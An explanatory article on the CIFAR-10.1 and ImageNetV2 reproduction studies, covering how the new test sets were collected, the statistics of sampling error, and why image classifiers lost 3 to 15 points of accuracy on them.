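# Accuracy drops on faithful reproductions of benchmark test sets

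## What does a test set measure, and why make a second one?

A benchmark is a fixed task with a public dataset and a score for comparing models. Two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dominated a decade of work on image classification, the task of naming the object in a picture. CIFAR-10 has very small photographs in ten classes, while the most common version of ImageNet has photographs of ordinary size in a thousand classes. A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, collected new test pictures for both, following the original procedures as closely as it could, and ran existing models on them. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) described the first attempt, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended it to ImageNet. Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by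 between 3 and 15 percentage points.

The group had tried to change only the photographs, so on the usual understanding of a test score, the scores should have stayed about the same. We can calculate how much variation to expect.

### What a test score estimates

A classifier takes an image and returns the name of a class. Researchers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of images, called the training set. A model's accuracy on these images is weak evidence that it can classify new ones, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the training set. Most of the CIFAR-10 models in these studies label almost every training image correctly. Researchers therefore keep some labelled images out of training to form a test set, and report a model's accuracy as the percentage of test images it labels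 correctly.

Nobody needs a machine to label 10,000 photographs that already have labels. The score matters as a forecast of how the model will do on pictures it has yet to meet, and the forecast rests on an idealisation. Suppose that some process turns out labelled images, and that each possible image x with its label y has a certain probability of coming out. Those probabilities make up the data distribution, D. For a model f, the quantity of real interest is its error over the whole distribution:

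L_D(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from D.

Accuracy is one minus this. No one can calculate L_D directly, since no one possesses D. What anyone can calculate is the error on a finite test set S of n examples:

L_S(f) = (number of examples in S with f(x) ≠ y) / n.

The error rate on S is a good estimate of L_D, the error rate on D, if the examples in S are independent draws from D and the model does not depend on S. Each test image is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability L_D, and over many tosses the fraction of wrong results settles near L_D. Recht and colleagues (2018) call this "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning".

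Both conditions are open to doubt in practice. Researchers have spent years choosing and tuning models by their scores on the same public test sets, which can inflate those scores (adaptive overfitting, discussed in a later section). D is also an idealization when the test set is a collection of photographs from the web. Search engines and hired labellers were used to build the collection, and nobody has written down the probabilities that this procedure implies.

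If the two conditions hold, the coin-tossing model also determines how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy by chance. For a true accuracy p and n test images, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give an accuracy within two standard deviations of p. The standard deviation is largest at p = 50%, where it is half a percentage point for 10,000 images, the size of Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set. The 95% interval for that test set is therefore at most about ±1 point, and the 99.99% interval is at most about ±2 points. Their new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images, so at a measured accuracy of 90% the 95% interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which gives ±0.6 points at 90% accuracy and ±0.3 points at 97%.

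A comparison of two test sets has to allow for chance variation in both scores. If a model with a true accuracy of 90% is scored on the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images and on 2,000 new ones from the same distribution, the standard deviations of the scores are 0.30 and 0.67 points. The standard deviation of their difference is about 0.73 points, so the two scores should differ by less than 1.5 points 95% of the time. The smallest drop that any model showed is twice that 1.5-point margin.

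These intervals cover only the error from random sampling. If the people picking new photographs tend to choose slightly harder ones, collecting more photographs does not remove that bias. The interval just narrows around the accuracy for a slightly harder distribution. Recht and colleagues also classify a systematic tilt towards harder images as a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the distributions behind two datasets, and not as sampling error.

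The theory holds up well, at least on the original CIFAR-10 images. The same group split the 50,000 training images into five parts of 10,000. For each of three network designs, it held out each part in turn as a test set and trained on the other four parts plus the original test images. All fifteen scores were within one percentage point of the same design's score on the official test set. One common design scored 93.6% on the official set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the other five. The official split was therefore not a lucky one, and accuracy barely changes when a new test set is drawn at random from the original images.

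### Where the original images came from

The cleanest way to get a second test set would have been to collect extra images at the start, split them all at random, and hold one part back for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such held-out set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to return to the original sources and repeat the collection process. The details of that process therefore matter more than they usually would.

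CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a much larger and messier collection. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, took every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and submitted each one to seven image search engines. After eight months of downloading, and after removing blank images and duplicates within each word, they had 79,302,017 pictures filed under 75,062 nouns. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels so that the whole set would fit on one hard disk. People in their experiments could still name the type of scene in more than 80% of colour images at this size. But when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about 44% of the pictures beyond the first hundred results for a word showed what the word named.

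In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) set out to extract a clean subset. (He counts 79,000 search terms in the parent collection, which differs from the count in the other primary account.) He paid students by the hour so they had no reason to rush. Each student took one class, such as ship, went through all the pictures filed under that word and under more specific terms, such as ocean liner and frigate, and removed those that did not belong.

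The instruction sheet for the student labelers survives, and much of it calls for judgment. The main criterion for including a picture was whether the student would be quite likely to give the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. Students were to reject line drawings but could keep fairly photorealistic drawings. They were also to reject any picture with two equally prominent objects, even two of the right class. Odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects were welcome if the student thought the right label would have come to mind without prompting. Wrongly including a picture was a worse mistake than wrongly excluding one. Krizhevsky then checked every label, removed near-identical pictures, and randomly split each class's 6,000 images into 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. CIFAR-10's training and test images therefore come from the same pool, as the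 theory requires.

Recht and colleagues did their work while Tiny Images was still available. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, the collection has since been retracted because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive information.

ImageNet is larger, with over 14 million labelled images in some 22,000 categories. The benchmark is a part of it, built for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers again started from WordNet and sent each category's synonyms to several search engines. The engines limited the number of results, so the organisers also lengthened the queries ("whippet" became "whippet dog") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

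The organisers had millions of candidate images, too many for a small team to check, so they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Several workers judged each image, and the organisers kept it only if a large enough majority said yes. The majority required varied by category, because people agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. To set the threshold for each category, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample of images. They then collected votes on each remaining image until it passed the threshold. The resulting labels were very accurate, with only 5 errors found in a hand check of 1,500 test images.

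Since 2012 the ImageNet benchmark has had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret and limited how often a team could submit answers, but anyone could download the validation labels. Most researchers therefore use the validation set as a test set and report accuracy on it. This is the ImageNet set that Recht and colleagues reproduced.

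ImageNet departs further than CIFAR-10 from the textbook assumption that training and test images come from the same source. The organisers took the training images from the existing ImageNet collection, then gathered further images for the competition and split these at random into validation and test sets. Recht and colleagues learned from one of the organisers that the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training images came from several search engines. The official validation set therefore already differs mildly in source from the training set, and published scores include any resulting loss of accuracy. Comparing old and new validation images is still fair, as long as the new ones also come from Flickr.

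### Copying a test set and changing one on purpose

If S′ is a new test set from the same source, cleaned by the same rules, then L_S(f) and L_S′(f) should agree up to sampling error. A reproduction tests this expectation. It is close to a minimum requirement for a benchmark score, because a score that holds for 10,000 particular photographs but not for the next 10,000 of the same kind is hard to use as evidence about anything else.

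Researchers had known for years that models do worse on data of a different kind from their training data. In the best-known demonstration, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Even when the pictures were cropped to show only cars, the classifier picked the right collection out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet tended to show racing cars.

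They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The classifiers were scored by average precision, which measures, out of 100, how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. The mean was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

That drop is far larger than any in the reproductions, but it is less surprising. Torralba and Efros concede that if "car" means the rear of a racing car in one collection, no reasonable algorithm trained on it will recognise a family saloon from the side. Part of the drop therefore comes from the models and part from differences in what cars look like across collections. The other collection may also be easier. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet pictures scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on other collections, because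 it scored very high on two easy ones.

Torralba and Efros sort the likely causes of dataset bias into four kinds. Collectors prefer certain sorts of picture, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers define the same category differently, and datasets differ in their examples of what falls outside a category. A faithful reproduction is an attempt to keep all four the same as in the original test set. It also uses pictures that no model developer has seen. Torralba and Efros's experiment did not, so it could not separate the effects of bias from those of adaptive overfitting.

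Other researchers alter the existing test images, for instance by adding random noise, rotating them by a fixed angle or overlaying artificial snow. Accuracy falls here as well, but the original score did not measure accuracy on such images. ImageNet, for example, contains few photographs of falling snow. Adversarial examples are a more extreme case. An attacker calculates a small change to an image to make the model fail, and the model often does, even though random changes of the same size would barely affect it. This is a problem for anyone who expects attacks, but the test score can still be perfectly accurate, because it is an average over ordinary images and the attacker searches for exceptions.

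A drop in accuracy on a reproduced test set is harder to dismiss because it can't be blamed on an attacker, on image corruption such as added snow, or on a change of data source. It is also harder to explain, because Recht and colleagues had tried to change nothing. Someone who adds noise to a picture knows exactly what changed, but they could not say which properties of their new images made the models fail.

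## How was CIFAR-10.1 made, and how far did accuracy fall on it?

CIFAR-10.1, the new CIFAR-10 test set, contains about 2,000 pictures, all from Tiny Images, the collection that Krizhevsky's students had searched almost a decade earlier to build CIFAR-10. Every search word used for CIFAR-10 still had unused pictures, so Recht and colleagues could take more from the same words.

### Building the new set

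Recht and colleagues first had to find the search keyword behind each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, so they looked up each picture's nearest neighbour in Tiny Images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers. Every CIFAR-10 picture had a match at distance zero, which is an exact copy filed under a known keyword.

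The keywords matter because each class contains a less typical mix of images than its name suggests. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" is third. In the bird class, the most common is "cassowary", a large flightless bird. Trucks labeled "fire truck" are mostly red and look quite different from those labeled "dump truck". Someone who collected new images using only the class names would probably get more airliners and fewer bombers, which alone could lower scores.

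Recht and colleagues therefore fixed the share of each keyword in advance. They took the 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rarer ones because learning them would have done little for a model's accuracy, and including them might have made the new set harder by accident. The match is about as close as a set of this size allows. Stealth bombers make up 0.92% of the original data and 0.94% of the new set, which is 19 pictures, and one picture more or less would change that share by 0.05 percentage points. The matching includes unlikely keywords too. A few of the original cat pictures came from the keyword "nougat", so CIFAR-10.1 has two cat pictures from that keyword.

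Two of the authors then divided the selection as Krizhevsky and his students had. One acted as the student labeller and, for each keyword, looked through the pictures already in CIFAR-10 before choosing from the remaining ones in Tiny Images, following Krizhevsky's instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. The other took Krizhevsky's role and removed any candidate that seemed unclear or contrary to the instructions. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of these criteria are subjective. A few keywords had too few pictures left after the review, so the labeller went back for more. The labeller had to look at every remaining picture only for "alley cat", a tiny part of CIFAR-10.

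The researchers drew the final set at random from the surviving candidates, keeping the keyword shares fixed. They then checked for near-duplicates, because a new picture that is almost the same as a training picture mostly tests a model's memory. They inspected the ten nearest neighbours of each new picture by eye, and removed the picture if it nearly duplicated another new one or anything in CIFAR-10. They drew replacements and checked again until they found nothing more to remove. The repository page, *CIFAR-10.1*, describes a few such rounds, some of which required extra candidates from Tiny Images.

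The researchers ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished. If they had known which pictures the models got wrong, they could have unintentionally favoured hard or easy ones. They first ran models on v4, a version with 2,021 pictures, and the main results come from it.

Krizhevsky's students chose from Tiny Images first, so the pictures still available include some that they may have seen and rejected. If the students tended to reject difficult pictures, the remaining ones are harder on average, however carefully someone follows the instruction sheet. To reduce this risk, Recht and colleagues kept the new set to about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10, so that they would seldom need to accept a doubtful picture. The small size helps, but nobody can say how much without knowing what the students rejected and why.

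### The scores

The 2019 version of the study covers 34 models. Thirty are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and learn those filters during training. The other four use an older method called random features, in which the filters are random patches cut from pictures and only the last stage of the model is trained. Recht and colleagues used other people's published code for the networks. For two common designs, VGG and ResNet, they used two implementations each, from separate sources and written for different software libraries, so that a mistake in one could not mislead them.

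All 34 models did worse on the new pictures. The table lists eight of the models, from best to worst, with accuracies in percent. The last column gives the new accuracy predicted by a straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to all the models.

| Model | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | New accuracy on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 93.6 |
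| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 91.4 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 89.4 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.3 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 84.5 |
| AlexNet-style network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 76.9 |
| Random features, 256,000 filters, mirrored training pictures | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 72.0 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 68.1 |

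The 110-layer ResNet, a typical case, scores 85.2% on the new pictures, about what the better random-features model scores on the old ones. By this measure, the drop in accuracy between the test sets is about as large as the whole gain from hand-built methods to a standard deep network.

The fitted line is

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7,

with both accuracies in percent. To see how firmly the data fix these two numbers, Recht and colleagues refitted the line to 100,000 random resamples of the data. The slope fell between 1.63 and 1.76 in 95% of them, and the constant between −78.6 and −67.5. These ranges are narrow enough to exclude a slope of 1, which would mean that every model lost the same number of points.

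Subtracting the new accuracy from the original gives the drop itself:

drop = 72.7 − 0.69 × original accuracy.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set therefore goes with a drop that is about 0.7 points smaller. One would expect the opposite if years of tuning to the old test set had inflated the later models' scores. The line is only a summary, and the best few models lie somewhat above it. A model on the line with a perfect score on the old test set would get 96.3% on the new one.

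The better models look less robust if one counts errors instead of correct answers, though both ways of counting are correct. The best model's error rate nearly triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The ResNet's slightly more than doubles, from 6.5% to 14.8%, and the weakest model's not quite doubles. A user who cares how often the system fails would find the best model's 2.9-point drop in accuracy at least as worrying as the weakest model's 15.4-point drop.

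The ranking of the models hardly changes. The top four and bottom five keep their places, and no other model moves by more than four places. An improvement on the old test set was therefore usually real, and sometimes larger than it had seemed. For example, Cutout, a technique that blanks out a random square of each training picture, raised the accuracy of one Shake-Shake network by a negligible 0.12 points on the original test set. Recht and colleagues found that it added about 1.5 points on the new one.

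The abstract of the 2018 version gives a drop of 4 to 10 points and that of the 2019 version gives 3 to 15, but the scores of the models that appear in both versions did not change. The 2018 abstract's range covers only deep networks and leaves out two AlexNet-style networks that lost 11 and 13 points. The discussion in the 2018 paper includes the random-features models and gives 4 to 15. For the 2019 version, the group added five networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for useful ways to distort training pictures, and dropped one of the AlexNet-style networks, which took the list from 30 models to 34. One of these five is the model that lost only 2.9 points. The new list also made the line steeper than in 2018, when it had a slope of 1.62 and a constant of −65.5.

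Conformal prediction also became less reliable on the new pictures. In this method, a model outputs a set of classes, and its users adjust the sets on labelled pictures until they contain the right class at a chosen rate. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives results for ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with a target of 80%. Sets adjusted on the old data contained the right class for only 66% of CIFAR-10.1 pictures. Adjusting them on new pictures restored the 80%, but made the sets about 50% larger.

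### Checks that failed to explain the drop

Sampling error is too small to explain losses this large. Recht and colleagues next looked for a flaw in the old test set, the new test set or the models' training that could by itself explain the drop.

Cross-validation, the re-splitting experiment in the previous section, rules out the first explanation, that the official test set was unusually easy. A Wide ResNet scored 96.0% to 96.5% on the five alternative test sets, slightly higher than its 95.7% on the official one, but only 89.7% on CIFAR-10.1. However, all of the alternative test sets contain pictures that Krizhevsky's students chose, so the experiment can't show whether those pictures as a whole are easier than the ones the students left out.

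Class imbalance was a second possible cause of the drop. Ships made up only 8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.1, compared with 10% in the official test set, because the dataset used only the 25 most common keywords per class and a large share of the rarer keywords belong to ships. Recht and colleagues made another version, v6, with the 50 most common keywords per class and exactly 200 pictures of each class. It shares over 90% of its pictures with v4, and they recommend it for future work.

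Balancing the classes changed accuracy little. Most of the weaker models gained around 0.3 points, the 110-layer ResNet rose from 85.2% to 85.4%, and the best model stayed at 95.5%. The largest gains were about three quarters of a point. The imbalance involved only about 2% of the pictures, so correcting it could change accuracy by at most about two points.

Recht and colleagues next tested the hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher picks before training. Researchers had chosen them with the old test set in view, so other values might suit the new pictures better. The team retrained a VGG network with seven values of the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), five of dropout (how much of the network to switch off at random during training) and five of weight decay (a penalty on large internal numbers). The best setting raised accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%,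 a small gain compared with the 8.3 points the network had lost. The gain amounts to about a dozen pictures, and part of it is probably luck, since they picked the best of many settings by its score on those same pictures.

Near-duplicates seemed a more promising explanation for the drop. While removing them from CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues found that about 800 pictures in the original test set, or 8%, showed the same object in the same pose as a training picture, with a different zoom, colour, stretch or slight shift. Most models get 99% to 100% of these right because they have memorised the training pictures. CIFAR-10.1 has no such near-duplicates, so accuracy was bound to drop somewhat.

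The size of this effect is easy to work out. Take a model with 93% accuracy on the old test set, assume that it gets every near-duplicate right, and let a be its accuracy on the remaining 92% of the pictures. Then

0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1,

so a = 0.85 / 0.92, or about 92.4%. Without the near-duplicates the model would have scored about 0.6 points lower, and VGG and ResNet models at this level actually lost 8 or 9 points. The effect is small because a model that gets 93% of everything right gains little from a few guaranteed successes. The same equation can be run backwards. For near-duplicates alone to lift a model from 85% to 93%, they would have to make up 53% of the test set.

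These three effects might add up. The VGG network from the tuning experiment scored 93.6% on the old test set and 85.3% on the new one. Near-duplicates account for roughly 0.6 points of the difference, better hyperparameters for at most 0.6 and class balance for about 0.35, which together explain at most about 1.5 of the 8.3 points. Recht and colleagues conjecture that the rest comes from small variations in how people chose the pictures. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) reports a statistical test that finds a clear shift between the two sets, but detecting a shift does not show what it consists of.

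A separate study of near-duplicates gives some unexpected support to this conjecture. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used its internal description of each picture, instead of raw pixels, to find the closest training picture to every test picture. One person then judged the pairs, starting with the closest and stopping after twenty clear non-duplicates in a row. They found 286 test pictures with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with one inside the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. Recht and colleagues counted more than twice as many. The two groups drew the line between duplicates and merely similar pictures differently, and Recht and colleagues looked at ten neighbours of each picture, while Barz and Denzler looked at one.

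Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images, again following Krizhevsky's instruction sheet, and kept the rest of the test set unchanged. The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points across six networks. They attributed the rise to the networks having memorised the labels of some of the images that were removed.

Their figures suggest that memorisation accounts for the smaller part of the increase in errors. A ResNet with 110 layers made 526 errors on the 10,000 original test pictures, none of them on pictures with a duplicate in the training set. It made 577 errors after those pictures were replaced. The network fails on about 5.4% of the rest of the old test set, so 325 equally difficult replacements would have added about 18 errors. The actual replacements added 51. The network therefore failed on at least 16% of them, close to the 14.8%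 error rate that Recht and colleagues measured for a ResNet of the same depth on CIFAR-10.1.

With only 325 pictures, the true error rate could be from about 12% to 20%, but even 12% is more than double the rate on the old pictures. Barz and Denzler had checked each replacement by hand and tried to avoid any distribution shift. Two groups therefore independently chose pictures from those Krizhevsky's students had left in Tiny Images, and both sets were harder for the models.

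## How was ImageNetV2 made, and how far did accuracy fall on it?

The drop on CIFAR-10.1 might come from too little training data, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, all of them tiny. ImageNet has about 24 times as many, each with roughly 100 times as many pixels. Recht and colleagues reasoned that if this extra variety made models more reliable, accuracy should stay about the same on a faithful copy of ImageNet's validation set. Instead, typical networks lost around 11 points, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10.1, and the best networks lost nearly as much as the typical ones.

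The copy, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each of the thousand classes, and is a fifth the size of the original validation set. The researchers kept it small on purpose. There are only so many good photographs of a given object from any one year, so a larger set would have had to cover a longer period, and photographs change over the years.

### From Flickr to a pool of candidates

The team searched Flickr, the main source of the original validation images, with a separate query for each of a class's WordNet synonyms. Flickr lets users choose the date range and sort order, and both could affect how hard the images were to classify.

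The team chose photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of the 2012 competition data, and 11 July 2013. The original organisers might already have taken most of the good pictures from the years they searched, and the remaining ones might include near-copies of ImageNet images that are hard to spot. Using later photographs also avoids a weakness of CIFAR-10.1, whose pictures all came from a collection that Krizhevsky's students had already picked through. The drawback is that ImageNetV2's pictures are slightly newer than the originals, so the choice doesn't rule out changes in photography over time, as searching the same years would have.

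The team sorted Flickr search results by upload date rather than by relevance or "interestingness", because those two rankings may depend on models trained on ImageNet. A search that puts the most recognisable photographs first would produce a test set that suits existing classifiers. Sorting by date keeps the new images independent of the models, but it may have made the pool less like the original one. If the original searches returned the most relevant pictures first, a list in date order would contain more atypical ones, which the later filtering would have to remove.

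The researchers first asked for up to 100 images per class and expected about a tenth to be usable. Where a class came up short, they worked through a fixed list of remedies:

1. Add a word from the parent category, if that word also appears in the definition of the class.
2. Raise the limit to 200 images.
3. Extend the period by a year, to July 2014.
4. Join compound words, for example "dialphone" for "dial phone".
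5. Choose other search words by hand, including translations.

The original organisers had also added parent words and translated queries. The full pool had 208,145 candidates. The first round could have supplied at most 100,000, so more than half came from the extra searches.

Sorting by date produced groups of similar pictures, because many people photograph the same event on the same day. For example, pictures of a single scene at the 2012 Olympics filled the results for "horizontal bar", the gymnastics apparatus. The original validation set has very few such groups. To look for near-duplicates, the team found each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours under three measures of similarity: raw pixels, the internal features that a trained VGG network computes from a picture, and a standard formula for structural similarity. They then inspected the closest pairs by eye and removed the duplicates,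 both within the pool and between the pool and ImageNet. As far as they know, ImageNet's original organisers had compared only raw pixels.

### How the crowd workers voted

Most of the candidates were still unusable. Some were blurry, some were paintings, and some were unrelated to the search word. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the first filtering, in tasks closely modelled on ImageNet's original ones. Each task showed a grid of 48 images for one class, and the worker ticked every photograph that contained the object, even if the object was partly hidden or the photograph also contained clutter, text or other objects. At least ten workers saw each grid.

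Each image's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who ticked it for its class. An image that nine of ten workers ticked has a selection frequency of 0.9.

The team also hid at least six original validation images in every grid, three from the class in question and three from a closely related one. They disguised the web addresses and matched the image sizes so that workers could not easily tell old images from new. From the hidden images, the team got selection frequencies for at least 20 old images per class, collected from the same workers, under the same instructions and in the same weeks as those for the new images.

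They needed those old images because they could not copy the original rule for accepting an image. That rule used a separate threshold for each category, which Russakovsky and colleagues describe as a preset probability that an image was good, given its votes. ImageNet's creators never published the thresholds, and they published only a summary of the algorithm that set them. Recht and colleagues note that the summary leaves out details such as how the algorithm grouped the images and how many it used.

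The workers had also changed. More than 49,000 people from 167 countries labelled images for the original project, and an experiment in 2018 could not use the workforce of 2010 to 2012. Even a published threshold might therefore have been of little use, because if the newer workers were more cautious, requiring seven votes out of ten would have been a stricter test in 2018 than in 2011.

### Matching the old images class by class

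The team used statistic matching, which means choosing new examples so that a measured property, here selection frequency, has the same distribution as in the old dataset. Matching the overall average would not have been enough, because selection frequency differs greatly between classes. Pictures of African elephants have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while pictures of metal nails score much lower because workers often confused them with fingernails.

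For each class, the researchers sorted the old images into five bins: below 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.8 or above. They then drew ten new images in the same proportions, picking at random from the candidates in each bin. Suppose a class has 20 old images with votes, of which 2 fall in the 0.4 to 0.6 bin, 6 in the 0.6 to 0.8 bin and 12 in the top bin. The shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the new set gets one, three and six images from those bins.

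When a bin ran out of candidates, the team took images from the next higher bin. This made the test set slightly easier but affected only 0.8% of the images. The finished set, called MatchedFrequency, has an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old images. It is the version most people mean by "ImageNetV2".

### Thirty-three rounds of review

Besides using votes to select images, the authors reviewed every image themselves, viewing the ten current choices for each class next to ten random validation images of the same class. They removed incorrect images, drawings and near-duplicates, along with pictures that were blurry, heavily edited or severely obstructed, or that showed the object very small. They also removed images that looked unlike the originals. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed models in museums or statues outdoors. The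 validation set had fewer of these, so the authors replaced some with pictures of live sharks.

After each pass, they drew replacements from the pool, sometimes after a new search, and reviewed the images again. The set stopped changing after 33 rounds, most of which altered only a few images.

This was a lot of intervention for a study that aimed to copy a procedure. Some of the criteria are subjective, and they are stricter than the workers' instructions, which said to accept an object even if something partly hid it. Recht and colleagues defend the review on the grounds that a test set with wrong labels is of little use, and that a drop caused by something obvious, such as too many black-and-white pictures, would not have taught anyone much.

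They also measured how the review affected accuracy. They had saved every intermediate version of the test set but ran no models on any of them until the set was final. A ResNet then scored about 4 points higher on the last version than on the first. The review therefore cannot have caused the drop, which would have been around 15 points without it. The 4-point rise also shows that a few people's judgment can noticeably change a score, even after ten workers have voted on each image.

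### The scores

Recht and colleagues tested 67 models, 64 of them convolutional networks. These range from AlexNet, which won the competition in 2012 and made such networks popular, to PNASNet, the most accurate model they tested. The other three use Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises hand-designed measurements of small patches of a picture. No public code existed for a competitive Fisher vector model, and the team's own version scored 17 points below the published results, so these three are only a rough baseline.

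The table gives the accuracies of seven of the models on MatchedFrequency. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model's first choice is the correct class, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct class is among its five best guesses.

| Model | Old top-1 | New top-1 | Drop in points | Old top-5 | New top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
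| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 11.9 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 93.6 | 86.1 |
| VGG, 19 layers, with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 91.8 | 83.5 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| Fisher vectors, largest version | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

Every convolutional network lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points of top-1 accuracy. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point at most.

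The 11-point drop leaves PNASNet at 72.2% on the new images, about what a plain 19-layer VGG network from 2014 scores on the old ones. Recht and colleagues make a similar comparison using top-5 accuracy, which falls from 96.2% to 90.1% for PNASNet. The best entry in the ImageNet competition reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so they conclude that the drop undoes about five years of progress, made while the field was moving quickly.

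A straight line again describes the networks well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. Resampling the data put the slope between 1.07 and 1.19 in 95% of cases, and the constant between −26.0 and −17.8. The slope is above 1, as on CIFAR-10, so better models lose less, but the effect is far weaker. Subtracting the new accuracy from the old gives

drop = 20.2 − 0.11 × original accuracy.

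A model with 60% accuracy on the old images should therefore lose 13.6 points, and one with 80% should lose 11.4. On CIFAR-10, the same 20-point gain in accuracy on the old images would shrink the drop by almost 14 points. If the linear trend on ImageNet continued, a model with a perfect score on the old images would still get about one in eleven of the new ones wrong.

The line's predictions are too low for very weak models. It predicts 18.8% for the largest Fisher vector model, which scored 24.1%, and 3.3% for the smallest, which scored 15.0%. A later section explains why a single line fits all 67 models when accuracy is plotted on a different scale, the probit scale.

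The ranking is almost as stable as on CIFAR-10. No model moves more than five places out of 67, and the four best models on the old images are still the four best on the new ones, though in a different order.

The researchers also repeated the cross-validation check. They randomly split 250,000 training images into five parts of 50,000 and held out each in turn as a test set. They added the official validation images to the training data to keep its size the same. A 50-layer ResNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.55% to 92.62% on the five parts and 92.5% on the official validation set. The published version of the same design scored 84.7% on the new images.

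This result also shows that taking the training and validation images from different sources lowered the official scores by only about a tenth of a point, even though nobody tried to hide the change of search engine. The model lost nearly 8 points on ImageNetV2, which was carefully built to match the original validation set.

### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues could not recover the original threshold, so they tried other ways of choosing images from the same candidates. Besides MatchedFrequency, they built two test sets called Threshold0.7 and TopImages. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class, chosen at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. TopImages has the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency. They reviewed both sets by hand to remove incorrect images, as they had with MatchedFrequency.

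The changes in the table are averages over the models, in percentage points, and the last three columns give top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change | PNASNet | ResNet-152 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 82.9 | 78.3 | 56.5 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 72.2 | 67.0 | 44.0 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 51.3 |
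| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 58.2 |

Average accuracy is about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency in top-1, and about 10 points higher in top-5. The convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it, are within 14 points of each other on the original images in top-1, and within 8 in top-5. The choice of sampling rule therefore changes accuracy by as much as the full range of network designs that came after AlexNet.

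Label errors do not explain most of the drop, since ImageNetV2's creators checked all three sets, though some mistakes remain. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) used an automatic check that changed 2.9% of the labels in MatchedFrequency and removed another 5.2% of its images.

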